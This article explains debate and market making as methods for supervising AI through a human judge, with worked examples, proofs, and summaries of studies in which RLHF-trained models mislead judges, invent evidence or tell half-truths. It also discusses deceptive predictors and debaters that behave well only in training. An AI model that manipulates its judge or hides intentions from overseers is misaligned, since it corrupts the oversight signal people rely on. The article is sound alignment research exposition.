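# Adversarial argument games and the robustness of a human judge's verdicts to persuasion

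## The problem of a judge who can be talked into things

Adversarial argument games are methods for training and supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Models present arguments to a human judge, and at least one of them must look for anything that would overturn the conclusion the judge is leaning towards. Researchers proposed the games for questions that people cannot settle by inspection, such as whether a very large program is safe to run or whether a plan has a flaw that its author didn't mention. The judge's answer is the training signal, so if a skilful speaker can persuade the judge of either answer, the signal mostly measures persuasive skill.

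This problem predates AI. A patient with a bad knee might hear one surgeon argue for an operation. Everything she says may be true, but she describes the patients who walked out of hospital after two days and leaves out those who did as well with exercises. The patient cannot read the scan and does not know which studies she left out, so his agreement mostly reflects how she argued and is weak evidence that he needs the operation. The researcher Katja Grace made the general point in *How to buy a truth from a liar* that an informant who can show any subset of the real evidence can probably make a case for either conclusion, so an employer who has not seen the evidence cannot pay extra for the truth.

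Now suppose the hospital promotes surgeons according to how many patients agree to treatment. Surgeons whose way of talking gets patients to agree will be promoted, and the others will copy them, even if none of them intends to be dishonest.

Developers of language models run a similar arrangement on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a bad habit more common. Their own subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their basic theorem covers any trait that an answer can have or lack. In an idealised version of the training, the new model gives each answer its old probability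 multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If a share p of the old model's answers to some question had the trait, that share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average multiplier for answers with the trait, m₀ the average for answers without it, and Z the average over all answers. Suppose, to put in some numbers, that 30 per cent of a model's answers leave out the main objection, and that raters like these smoother answers enough to give them an average multiplier of 2, against 1 for the rest. Then Z is 1.3 and the share of answers with the omission climbs from 30 to about 46 per cent. Nobody asked for omissions.

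Training of this kind can only enlarge a gap between m₁ and m₀ that the raters create. If raters noticed every omission and marked it down, m₁ would fall below m₀, and the same procedure would make omissions rarer. The problem is therefore worst where the judge cannot check the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can do them or judge the result. A model can learn the tasks a person can do by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are beyond the person's ability, but the person can still recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find unaided, and an approving verdict may have no connection to the answer's quality.

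How often this happens in ordinary training is less certain than the incentive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured separately how often answers were correct and how often people given a few minutes judged them correct. Across two set-ups with questions about long passages and one with programming problems, RLHF raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points and barely changed correctness. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious faults. In the question-answering task, the model that supplied the rewards was not given the passage, and the model in training was given a version cut so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained the answer. When they repeated one set-up with the full text and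 a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The size of the original effect is therefore in doubt, but the re-run fits the narrower point about checking. With the passage in view, pursuing approval came with a large gain in accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again, the newer model learned little beyond chance, although, unlike in the original set-up, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

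Two other experiments produced results consistent with the incentive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its answers the top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the paper also recorded more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

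In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small language models almost entirely for shifting a listener's belief. The models played prosecutor in games built from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. When the juror began at 10 per cent, training raised the smallest model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six. The trained models also invented evidence in a game they had not trained on, in which a nutritionist advises a patient. Some of the invention was error rather than deceit, since the trained models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Honest appeals to logic were associated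 with large shifts in belief, as misrepresentation was, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. However, the juror in these games was a model, and no one argued for the defence.

### Adding an adversary

Argument games supply the missing defence. In the surgeon's case, a game would add a second doctor whose only job is to tell the patient whatever would most change his mind. The surgeon then gains little by not mentioning the exercises, because the second doctor will bring them up before the patient decides. If the surgeon's pay depends on what the patient concludes after hearing both doctors, she gains nothing from an impression that will not last until then. Irving and colleagues express the hope for debate as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

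The judge, written H in formulas, is the human who reads the arguments and answers the question, though many experiments use a weaker model instead. The predictor, M, is a model that forecasts the judge's final verdict. The adversary, Adv, is a model that supplies arguments and is rewarded for changing the forecast. The transcript is the question and all the arguments so far. The final verdict is the answer or probability the judge gives after reading the complete transcript.

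Evan Hubinger proposed market making in *AI safety via market making* (2020). A predictor estimates the probability that the judge will eventually say yes, and an adversary looks for the argument that will move the judge furthest from that estimate. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

In debate, two models give answers and then take turns attacking each other's case, and the judge picks a winner. To win, each debater has to anticipate what the judge will conclude, and no separate model makes that prediction.

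Grace proposed paying an untrustworthy informant each time you change your mind, so that the informant keeps producing evidence until none is left that would change it again. Debate followed in 2018. Hubinger derived market making from debate in 2020 and noticed only afterwards how closely it resembled Grace's scheme. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues revised debate to deal with a dishonest speaker who breaks an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to check. In their version, one model proposes the parts and the other assigns each a probability. They corrected the main theorem in July 2026.

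### Stable, robust and true

Suppose a model predicts an 80 per cent chance that the patient will finally choose the operation. The prediction is stable if the adversary's best argument leaves it at 80. The patient's verdict is robust if no further available argument would change it. The verdict is true if the operation really is the better course for this knee. These properties are distinct, but much of the appeal of these games comes from assuming that a stable prediction means a robust verdict, and that a robust verdict is a true one.

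A prediction can be stable even when the verdict is fragile. A broken predictor that answers 50 per cent to every question is perfectly stable, but its answers carry no information about the patient. More realistically, the adversary may have missed some evidence, such as the trial that compared surgery with exercises. The forecast can then stay at 80 per cent through any number of rounds, even though a friend who has read that trial would change the patient's decision in five minutes.

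A judge can feel sure of a verdict that one more argument would overturn. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over where to go on holiday. One side proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge finds Bali obviously better until he hears that his passport will not arrive in time. He then favors Alaska, until the other side mentions an expedited passport service. He could have stopped at either of his first two verdicts feeling sure, even though an argument that already existed would have changed his mind.

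A verdict can be true but fragile. A patient may rightly decline an operation even though a fluent surgeon could talk him into it. A false verdict that no argument will shift is a worse problem for the games. Hubinger allows for this in the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, where he writes that some bad arguments may remain more convincing to a person than any good one, even after the person has heard every possible reply. For example, a patient who has once pictured himself in a wheelchair may take each statistic about exercises as one more reason to hurry into the operation.

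The essay *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the same point with a market. Suppose people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Competition among sellers still drives the price down to the cost of production, but the shops sell too many lollipops. Competition likewise makes each debater present the most persuasive argument it can find. If the judge makes systematic errors, the most persuasive argument is one that exploits them, and a stronger debater exploits them better.

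A commenter on Hubinger's post described a degenerate case in which an adversary's first message gets the judge to adopt an extreme answer and read no further. Later arguments then leave the verdict unchanged, so the forecast is stable and the verdict technically meets the definition of robustness, but only because the judge has stopped reading.

### The vocabulary of games

What the players do at the end of training depends on what pays, and game theory has standard terms for this.

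A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the others do. If your friend will be waiting at the station café and you want to meet her, your best response is to go there.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Two drivers who meet on a road and each keep to their own left are in equilibrium, because neither gains by swerving alone. Both keeping right is also an equilibrium. The definition does not distinguish better equilibria from worse ones or refer to truth.

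A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, as when two people divide ten pounds. Debate is zero-sum because only one side can win the judge's verdict.

A pure strategy always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a mixed strategy chooses at random. The standard example is matching pennies, in which Anna and Ben each show a coin. Anna takes Ben's penny if the faces match, and Ben takes Anna's if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by showing the other face. If Ben shows heads with probability q, Anna gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails. One of these is positive unless q is one half, so Anna can profit from any other q. The same reasoning applies to Anna's choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss their coins, and each then breaks even on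 average.

Something similar could happen in market making. Another commenter on Hubinger's post worried that whenever the predictor gets close to the judge's final answer, the adversary may gain by switching arguments, so training has no fixed point unless the strategies are mixed.

Log loss is a rule for charging a forecaster. A predictor that gives probability p to "yes" pays −ln p if the judge says yes and −ln(1 − p) if the judge says no. Let the real chance of a yes be q. The average charge is then

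L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the charge is lowest. Honesty is the cheapest policy. If the patient will choose the operation with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 costs 0.61 on average, a timid 0.5 costs 0.69, and a boastful 0.9 costs 0.76. A forecast of 1 risks an infinite charge.

Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and many payment schemes that look sensible lack it. Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, $4 and $2 at 75 per cent confidence, and a flat $2 for "unsure". They chose the scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidences as probabilities. The warning is justified, because a judge with no idea whether a program works earns $5 on average by claiming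 certainty, $3 by claiming 75 per cent confidence, and $2 by honestly answering "unsure".

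## How market making trains a predictor against an adversary

Hubinger first sets out market making for questions with a yes-or-no answer. Let the judge be the patient with the bad knee, and let the question, Q₀, be whether an operation would be better for him than a course of exercises. The predictor and the adversary are both language models. A run starts at t = 0 and goes through these steps:

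1. The predictor M reads the transcript Qₜ and gives pₜ, its forecast of the probability that the judge will finally assign to "yes".
2. The adversary Adv reads the same transcript and writes an argument, xₜ.
3. The argument joins the transcript, which becomes Qₜ₊₁.
4. The count t rises by one and the procedure returns to step 1. It leaves this loop once the forecast has stopped changing, or after a fixed number of rounds.
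5. The judge H reads the whole transcript and gives p*, his own final probability of "yes".

In the original version of *AI safety via market making*, the adversary saw only the transcript and the latest forecast. Hubinger later let it ask the predictor any question, so that its arguments could cite the answers. With this access, the adversary could also test a draft argument on the predictor before submitting it.

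Both models then receive a loss for each step. The predictor's is

Loss of M at step t = −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ)

This is log loss with the judge's final probability, p*, in place of the true probability, so it is lowest when pₜ equals p*. The loss at every step uses the same p*. Even the opening forecast, which the predictor makes before any arguments, is scored against the judge's final probability rather than what he thought at the time.

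The adversary's loss is

Loss of Adv at step t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

A negative loss is a reward, so the adversary's reward is how far its argument moves the forecast, in either direction. The judge affects that reward only through the predictor, which has to learn how he reacts.

The predictor makes no forecast after the last argument, and Hubinger offers two ways to supply one. The developers can use the judge's verdict p* instead, or they can run the predictor once more on the complete transcript. The verdict is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs only a number to calculate the reward. Some other training methods calculate how a slight change in the argument would have changed the forecast. These methods need the extra run because they have to trace the calculation back through the predictor, which is impossible with a human judge.

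### A run with numbers

Suppose the predictor starts with a forecast of 0.30. The adversary describes patients who walked out of hospital two days after the operation, and the forecast rises to 0.55. The adversary then argues that patients who did exercises were doing just as well a year later, and the forecast falls to 0.32. A remark about the patient's age raises it to 0.33. Finally, the adversary argues that the physiotherapist's clinic is hard to reach by bus. The patient reads all four arguments and gives a verdict of 0.35.

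| Step t | Forecast pₜ | Adversary's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.648 |

The last reward is the distance from 0.33 to the verdict. The predictor's first loss is −0.35 ln 0.30 − 0.65 ln 0.70 = 0.421 + 0.232 = 0.653, and its last is −0.35 ln 0.33 − 0.65 ln 0.67 = 0.388 + 0.260 = 0.648. A perfect forecast of 0.35 would still have given a loss of 0.647, because the patient remained unsure.

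The predictor's least accurate forecast was 0.55, just after the story about the quick recoveries, so training pushes it to react less to such stories when a good reply exists. If it had stayed near 0.35 throughout, the adversary would have received almost no reward for the story and would have had to look for an argument with a lasting effect on the patient. Hubinger hopes that this pressure on both models eventually produces a predictor whose opening forecast already accounts for the whole exchange. However, a forecast that no longer moves is weaker evidence than one might expect.

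A user asks the trained predictor a yes-or-no question and gets its forecast, p₀, without any arguments. The developers discard the adversary because the predictor it is trained against keeps changing. The predictor learns to allow for whatever moved its forecast earlier in training, so Hubinger doubts that the adversary would be of much use by the end.

The stopping rule affects what the predictor learns. If every run ends after six rounds, for example, the predictor learns what people think after six rounds, even if their opinions are still changing. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested stopping only when the forecast has converged and discarding questions that take too long. Hubinger replied that he had meant to use convergence. The commenter also asked about questions that people argue over for centuries without settling, such as whether an educated person in 1690 should have thought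 liberal democracy was a good idea. Hubinger could not say what a predictor would do with a question that needs far more argument than any in its training.

Trying out the procedure is much easier than testing the training. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, used openly available language models for the parts in a notebook but did not implement the reinforcement learning. It shows that models can follow the steps, but not how the two losses would change them, and Holmes acknowledges that it does not evaluate whether the proposal works.

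### The market in market making

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, and the price of a share is an estimate of the event's probability. Hubinger's analogy depends on a trader who can affect the event, which traders normally can't do.

Suppose an office has a market on whether Tom will come to Friday's party. A "yes" share costs $0.30 and a "no" share $0.70. You have Tom's phone number and $30, which is too little to shift the price. If you buy 100 "yes" shares and then tell him that his favourite band is playing, the chance that he comes rises to 0.55, and you can expect to collect $55. If you instead buy about 43 "no" shares and tell him that the office choir will be singing, the chance falls to 0.05, and you can expect to collect about $41.

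In general, with a price p, a budget B and an action a that changes the probability to pₐ, the best expected return is

B × max( pₐ / p , (1 − pₐ) / (1 − p) )

The trader earns more the further it moves the probability from the price, in either direction. Hubinger points out that this is much like rewarding the distance moved, except that the reward grows at a different rate on each side of the price. This can change which move a player chooses. At a price of 0.30, the trader prefers raising the probability by 25 percentage points to lowering it by 29, while an adversary rewarded by |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ| prefers the larger drop.

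If the price stays at $0.30 even though anyone with money to bet may phone Tom, it is roughly the chance that he would come after hearing everything useful anyone could tell him, even if nobody has phoned. In market making, the judge's final opinion takes the place of Tom's attendance, and arguments take the place of the phone calls. The predictor is the market maker, who quotes the price, and the adversary is the trader. Hubinger describes the settled price as an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium, the opinion the judge would hold after hearing all the arguments on either side. One difference he mentions is that a training run has to end after some number of steps, while a market can stay open. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later proposed market making for systems of several language models.

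### Answers in words

A probability alone is of limited use, particularly from a system that will sometimes be wrong and gives no reasons. So Hubinger extends the method to open questions, such as what the patient should do about his knee. The predictor now assigns a probability to every piece of text the judge might write as his final answer, which language models can already do. If the judge's final answer is A, the predictor's loss at each step is −ln of the probability it assigned to A at that step.

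With many possible answers there is no single price whose movement could serve as the adversary's reward. Hubinger uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution does as a forecast of another:

Reward of Adv at step t = Σ new(a) × ln( new(a) / old(a) )

The sum runs over all answers a, where "old" is the predictor's distribution before the argument and "new" is its distribution afterwards. The result is the average extra log loss from keeping the old forecast if the new one were right.

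Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to "operate", 0.3 to "exercise" and 0.1 to "wait". An argument that swaps the probabilities of "operate" and "exercise" earns the adversary 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.6 ln 2, or about 0.21. An argument that instead moves 0.3 from "operate" to "wait" earns about 0.35. The reward is larger when the argument makes the judge take seriously an answer that the predictor had nearly ruled out, whereas a count of percentage points moved would score both arguments the same.

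The developers can then deploy a predictor that writes answers as well as assigning probabilities to them. Hubinger also sees an advantage over debate, in which two debaters present the two most convincing positions. The adversary in market making can raise other positions too, if they would change the forecast.

### Questioning earlier copies of the adversary

The adversary can earn a reward by lying. The story about quick recoveries moved the forecast from 0.30 to 0.55, and it would have done so even if the patients did not exist. To counter this, Hubinger proposes cross-examination, which he borrows from a version of debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote the argument, and the adversary at the next step can question that copy. It might ask which hospital the patients were in, then ask again in different words. If researchers have tools for reading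 a model's internal workings, the adversary could use those too.

Once the later adversary has found a contradiction, it has a strong incentive to report it. The judge then disregards the story, the forecast drops back to about 0.30, and the adversary earns roughly as much for exposing the lie as the lie itself earned. Over many runs, the predictor should learn that the judge always discovers such lies. It will then stop reacting to them, and they will no longer earn anything.

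*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey that classes market making as a variant of debate, describes cross-examination as ensuring that false arguments are discarded. Hubinger's claim is weaker. He expects cross-examination to discourage lies that a later copy would catch, and only hopes that this covers all lies. Cross-examination is also less effective against a speaker who tells the truth selectively. If the quick recoveries were real, questioning the saved copy would reveal no contradiction, and the judge would still need the missing fact about exercises.

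### Paying a liar to change your mind

The idea of paying for changes of mind predates market making. In Grace's scheme, an employer pays an informant for each one. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper, considered the scheme and eventually decided it was untenable. *AI safety via market making* reports his objection that a liar who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces to get more money.

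An informant who is paid the size of each change in a judge's belief gains nothing by splitting up evidence that all points the same way. Raising the belief from 0.1 to 0.4 earns 0.3, whether in one step or three. Splitting earns more only when the belief reverses direction along the way. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and the complete evidence would make him certain, one way or the other. An informant who presents it all at once earns 0.5. Suppose instead that the informant divides it into pieces that each move the belief by 0.1, some up and some down. If the judge weighs each piece correctly, his belief is equally likely to move either way, so it wanders until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 5 × 5 = 25 pieces on average, which earn 2.5. With pieces that move the belief by only 0.01, it takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the informant earns 25, although the employer ends up no better informed than if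 she had paid 0.5.

Real evidence rarely comes in such small pieces, but the problem can arise with just two. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an abstract example, and the following burglary case is a concrete version of it. A juror thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the accused man broke into a house. She learns that a neighbour saw him outside it that night, and her estimate rises to 0.4. She then learns that he lives across the road, and her estimate falls to 0.2.

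Suppose an informant knows both facts and receives a reward equal to the size of each change in the juror's current belief. Mentioning only the sighting earns 0.3, and giving both facts in one message earns only 0.1. Mentioning the sighting, waiting for the juror to react and then adding the address earns 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. So an informant with one chance to speak leaves out the address, and one with two chances delays it. Both would earn less by giving the juror a fair account at the start.

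Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reward the informant for improving the juror's log score, rather than by distance. The score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what really happened. They put the gain at ln 0.4 − ln 0.1, about 1.39, for the claim alone and at ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, about 0.69, for the claim with its context, but these are the gains only if the man is guilty. Averaged over guilt and innocence, using the juror's belief after each message, the gains are about 0.31 and 0.04. In both calculations, the informant does better to leave the context out.

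### Paying by the forecast

Market making rewards the informant for changing the predictor's forecast of the final verdict, which can remove the reward for telling the half-truth. Suppose both facts will come out before the juror decides. If the predictor already has them, it forecasts 0.2 from the start, and messages about either fact earn nothing. A predictor that starts without them may still have learned from earlier runs that men whom neighbours see outside a house at night often live nearby. If so, it moves from 0.1 to 0.2 when the informant reports the sighting and stays there when the address comes up. The informant earns a total of 0.1 for the two facts, however they are arranged.

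This works only as far as the predictor can foresee the missing fact. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, given the claim, there was a two-thirds chance of context that would have raised the belief to 0.5 and a one-third chance of context that would lower it to 0.2. A predictor that can't tell which to expect should forecast ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.4. The forecast then changes as the juror's belief did, and giving the facts one after the other earns 0.5 again.

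Someone also has to mention the context before the game ends. If the game stops after the juror hears about the sighting, the juror's verdict will be 0.4, and a predictor that forecasts 0.4 is correct. An argument made at the last step therefore goes unanswered, just as a half-truth told to the juror in private would. This is another reason to run the game until the forecast settles.

### Why the adversary has to be short-sighted

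Hubinger's remedy for splitting is to require a myopic adversary, one that optimizes only its reward for the current step. Such an adversary gains nothing by saving evidence for later, so it presents everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction at once. With the 2,500 scraps, it would hand over all those that point towards "yes", and the next step's adversary would hand over those that point towards "no". The judge would hear the evidence in two messages, though his opinion might swing wildly between them.

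The scheme needs both myopia and a forecast that anticipates the address. Myopia stops the informant from releasing evidence that points the same way a little at a time, but only the forecast removes the reward for leaving out the address. If the reward depended on the juror's current belief instead, even a myopic informant would lead with the bare sighting, because 0.3 is more than 0.1.

Christiano raises the same worry in a different form in *Adversarial collaboration*, an Arbital essay that credits discussions with Grace. He imagines an employer who must get a design for an advanced AI from people much cleverer than himself. Team A earns a reward for a plan that the employer thinks is good, and team B for convincing him that it isn't. If the argument takes several rounds, Christiano would bring in a new team A each time, so that nobody can gain from having an earlier plan rejected. This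 has much the same effect on human employees as myopia, since a team that will be gone by the next round has little reason to prepare for it. Christiano also expects team B to try scare stories, emotional appeals and claims that the flaws are serious but too subtle to explain. In such cases the employer could call a tie, dropping the plan without paying team B.

Because the same language model takes part in every round, the developers have to make it short-sighted, so that it cares only about the current round. Hubinger considers this requirement "more of a feature than a bug". Other proposals need something similar. In imitative amplification, for example, a model learns to copy a person who can consult that same model, and a far-sighted model might influence the person to become easier to copy. Debate needs debaters that care only about the current debate, because otherwise one of them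 might behave well during training in order to act differently after deployment.

A debater may plan within a debate, so an inspector would have to work out whether its planning stops when the debate ends. In market making, neither model should plan over several steps at all. Hubinger suspects that it is easier to detect whether such planning exists than how far it extends, but he gives no test of this.

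To enforce myopia, Hubinger adds a term to each model's loss. The judge, with the predictor's help, estimates the probability that the model is not myopic, and a higher estimate means a higher loss. This is circular when the model is the predictor, because the judge relies on the predictor to inspect itself. Hubinger aims to penalise long-range planning when it first appears, before the predictor has become deceptive, and he notes that the predictor would need training on questions about whether a model is myopic.

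Cross-examination can't replace this check, because it exposes only the adversary, and people will use the predictor. A forecast can influence what it predicts. If the patient hears that he will probably choose the operation, he may become more likely to choose it. A far-sighted predictor could pick whichever forecast would make itself come true. Hubinger wants one that predicts what the judge would think if he never saw the forecast.

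What counts as myopic is itself in dispute, and the answer affects whether the training can settle down at all.

### Paying for improvement

Market making rewards the sighting and the address alike, although one moved the juror further from her final estimate and the other moved her back toward it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh look for rewards that reflect how much a message helped, as judged by the listener once she knows more.

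Someone who wants to buy information cannot tell what it is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model inspect the information and decide for her whether to buy it. The model may still lack context, as the juror did. The Recursive Inspection Protocol therefore lets it go back to the market and buy information about whether the first offer is worth having, and so on down to a fixed depth.

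What the model learns while judging offers has to stay available for the original decision. Suppose a buyer is choosing between raw legumes, which are toxic, rice, which is unhealthy, and boiled legumes, which are best. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic. Another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins, which helps the model judge the first offer. If the model uses the second fact only to decide which information to buy and then loses it, the buyer settles for rice. A buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer provably does at least as well on average with this protocol as with any other that bases each decision on the same kinds of permitted information. In particular, no decision may use for free the offers that sellers made to help with it.

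This suits sellers who already have the information to hand. For training a model that must work out what to say, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different reward, which they present as a generalisation of market making to tasks beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, speak in turn. After each message the evaluator notes what she would now decide, and the game ends when the next copy expects to do best by adding nothing. The value of message n is

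U(decision after message n) − U(decision before it) − cost of message n

where U measures how well a decision turns out. The evaluator can't observe U directly, so at the end she estimates each value in the light of everything she has heard, and the estimate is that copy's reward.

In the burglary case, with the logarithmic score and no costs, the juror ends at 0.2. Judged from there, her move from 0.1 to 0.4 looks like a mistake, so the copy that mentioned only the sighting gets about −0.05. The copy that added the address gets 0.09. A copy that gives both facts together gets 0.04, the sum of the two separate rewards. In general, the total reward depends only on where the evaluator started, where she finished and what the messages cost, because the score of each decision in between is added once and subtracted once, so splitting a message into pieces no longer increases the total.

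The copies could still do better by agreeing to stop early. If they all kept quiet about the address, the juror would finish at 0.4, and their total would be 0.31 instead of 0.04. The design therefore sets no limit on the number of copies, so another copy could always join and profit from breaking the agreement.

The paper then describes the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy's strategy is a best response to anything the earlier copies might have said, including things they would not in fact say. Only the first copy speaks in this equilibrium. Its message is what the paper calls inextensible, which roughly means that no later copy can profit by adding to it, because any addition that looks profitable would provoke a damaging reply. The first copy chooses the inextensible message that seems most valuable to the evaluator when she hears it.

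That message need not be the one that would help her most, as the paper concedes with an example. The version here keeps the paper's structure but adds the boiler. A family is deciding whether to keep its boiler, and given what the family knows, keeping it is better by one unit of value. One copy could easily point out that the flue is cracked, and the family would then replace the boiler, which is the right decision given all the facts. However, another copy could just as easily reply that the boiler passed its inspection in spring. The crack appeared after the inspection, but proving this takes a laboratory test that costs 100 units. Nobody will pay for the test, so the reply would stand and the first copy would lose by having mentioned the flue. The first copy therefore says nothing, and the family keeps the boiler.

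Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope for a theorem showing that the equilibrium message falls short of the best one by no more than some measure of how hard the best one is to defend. They have not proved it. In their example, this bound would be 100 units while the family actually loses one, so the bound would be informative only where correct arguments are easy to defend.

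## What a stable prediction guarantees

Suppose a run of market making has brought the forecast to 0.35, and the adversary's next argument moves it only to 0.37. Hubinger argues in *AI safety via market making* that once the forecast has settled like this, no single further argument should change it much, because otherwise the adversary would have used that argument. A short proof shows that this holds under two conditions.

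Let Q be the current transcript and X the set of arguments the adversary could add to it. Write M(Q) for the forecast. Write V(Q) for the expected final verdict, which is the average of the verdicts the judge might give if the game continued from Q to its end. Assume that:

- the predictor is accurate on every transcript one argument longer, so M(Q + x) = V(Q + x) for every argument x in X;
- the adversary finds the argument x̂ that moves the forecast furthest.

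If x̂ moves the forecast by at most d, then whichever argument in X comes next, the expected final verdict will lie within d of the current forecast. To prove this, take any x in X. Then

|V(Q + x) − M(Q)| = |M(Q + x) − M(Q)| ≤ |M(Q + x̂) − M(Q)| ≤ d

The equality holds because the predictor is accurate, and the first inequality holds because no argument moves the forecast further than x̂ does. If the current forecast is accurate too, M(Q) equals V(Q), so no available argument shifts the expected final verdict by more than d. In the example, the patient's expected verdict stays between 0.33 and 0.37 whatever the adversary adds.

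Real models will meet these conditions only approximately. If each forecast can be wrong by up to ε, and the adversary's argument falls short of the best one by up to η, the bound becomes d + η + 2ε. The forecast error counts twice because the forecasts before and after the argument can both be wrong. With d and η at 0.02 and ε at 0.05, an argument could still shift the expected verdict by 0.14, seven times the observed movement.

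The bound also applies only to the average verdict. A patient whose final verdict will certainly be 0.35 has the same expected verdict as one whose final verdict is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.65. An argument that gave the first patient the second's spread of possible verdicts would not change the forecast.

### Accuracy on arguments that nobody makes

The accuracy condition covers every argument in X, including those the adversary never uses. Training corrects the predictor only on transcripts that occur, so it can leave errors on those that don't.

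Suppose the patient's brother nearly died under anaesthetic. A remark about anaesthetics would lower the patient's verdict from 0.35 to 0.05, but the predictor has had no examples of such remarks and would wrongly keep its forecast at 0.35. When an adversary tests the remark on the predictor, the forecast doesn't change, so the adversary drops the remark. The patient therefore never reads it, and the predictor never gets the example that would correct its error.

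Hubinger's two ways of scoring the last argument reward the remark about anaesthetics differently. If the developers run the predictor once more on the complete transcript, the remark earns nothing, even in the last round. If they use the judge's verdict instead, an adversary that happens to try the remark in the last round earns 0.30, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Using the verdict therefore rewards the adversary for finding the predictor's blind spots, though only in the last round.

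### A predictable adversary

Now suppose the predictor is accurate everywhere, but the adversary no longer has to look for the best argument. The game has room for one argument, and the patient believes whatever story he hears. A story about quick recoveries moves him to 0.9, and a story about an infected knee moves him to 0.1. The adversary always tells the recovery story out of habit.

The predictor learns this habit and forecasts 0.9 from the start. In every run, the adversary tells the story, the forecast stays at 0.9, and the patient's verdict is 0.9. The prediction is stable and correct, but the unused story would have shifted the verdict by 0.8.

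The same thing happens in longer games. If the adversary always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the predictor has all the information that choice depends on, the predictor can work out the whole transcript in advance. Each new argument then adds no information. The patient's opinion may move from 0.3 to 0.6 and back as he reads, while the forecast stays at his final opinion.

An adversary that searched properly would try the infection story on the predictor, see the forecast drop to 0.1, and receive a reward of 0.8. The predictor would then have to learn the new habit. Whether play can ever settle after that is a separate problem.

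### Accurate forecasts do not drift

This example depends on a general property of forecasts, which is that a forecaster who expects a later figure to be higher on average should give a higher figure now. Suppose a ferry company puts the chance of a Saturday sailing at 60 per cent. On Friday, a new weather map will change the chance to either 80 per cent or 20 per cent. If both of those figures will be accurate, the probability of getting 80 per cent must be two thirds, because ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60.

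In market making, an accurate forecast pₜ is the average final verdict over all the ways the game might continue from the transcript Qₜ. Each continuation begins with some next argument. One can therefore take the average verdict after each possible argument, which is pₜ₊₁, and then average those figures according to how likely the adversary is to use each argument. The result is the same overall average:

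average of pₜ₊₁, given Qₜ = pₜ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected change is always zero, regardless of the adversary or how easily the judge is swayed. An argument moves an accurate forecast only to the extent that the predictor hadn't already accounted for it, and an accurate predictor fully accounts for an adversary with fixed habits.

The property gives developers a partial test. If forecasts rise on average after the first argument, the predictor is making an error it could have corrected in advance. But a predictor can pass this test on every transcript that occurs and still be wrong about the remark on anaesthetics.

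It also limits how long an accurate forecast can keep moving. Because each move averages zero given everything before it, the products of different moves average zero too. The average squares of the moves therefore add up to the average square of the total change:

sum of the averages of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = average of (final forecast − p₀)² ≤ p₀(1 − p₀) ≤ ¼

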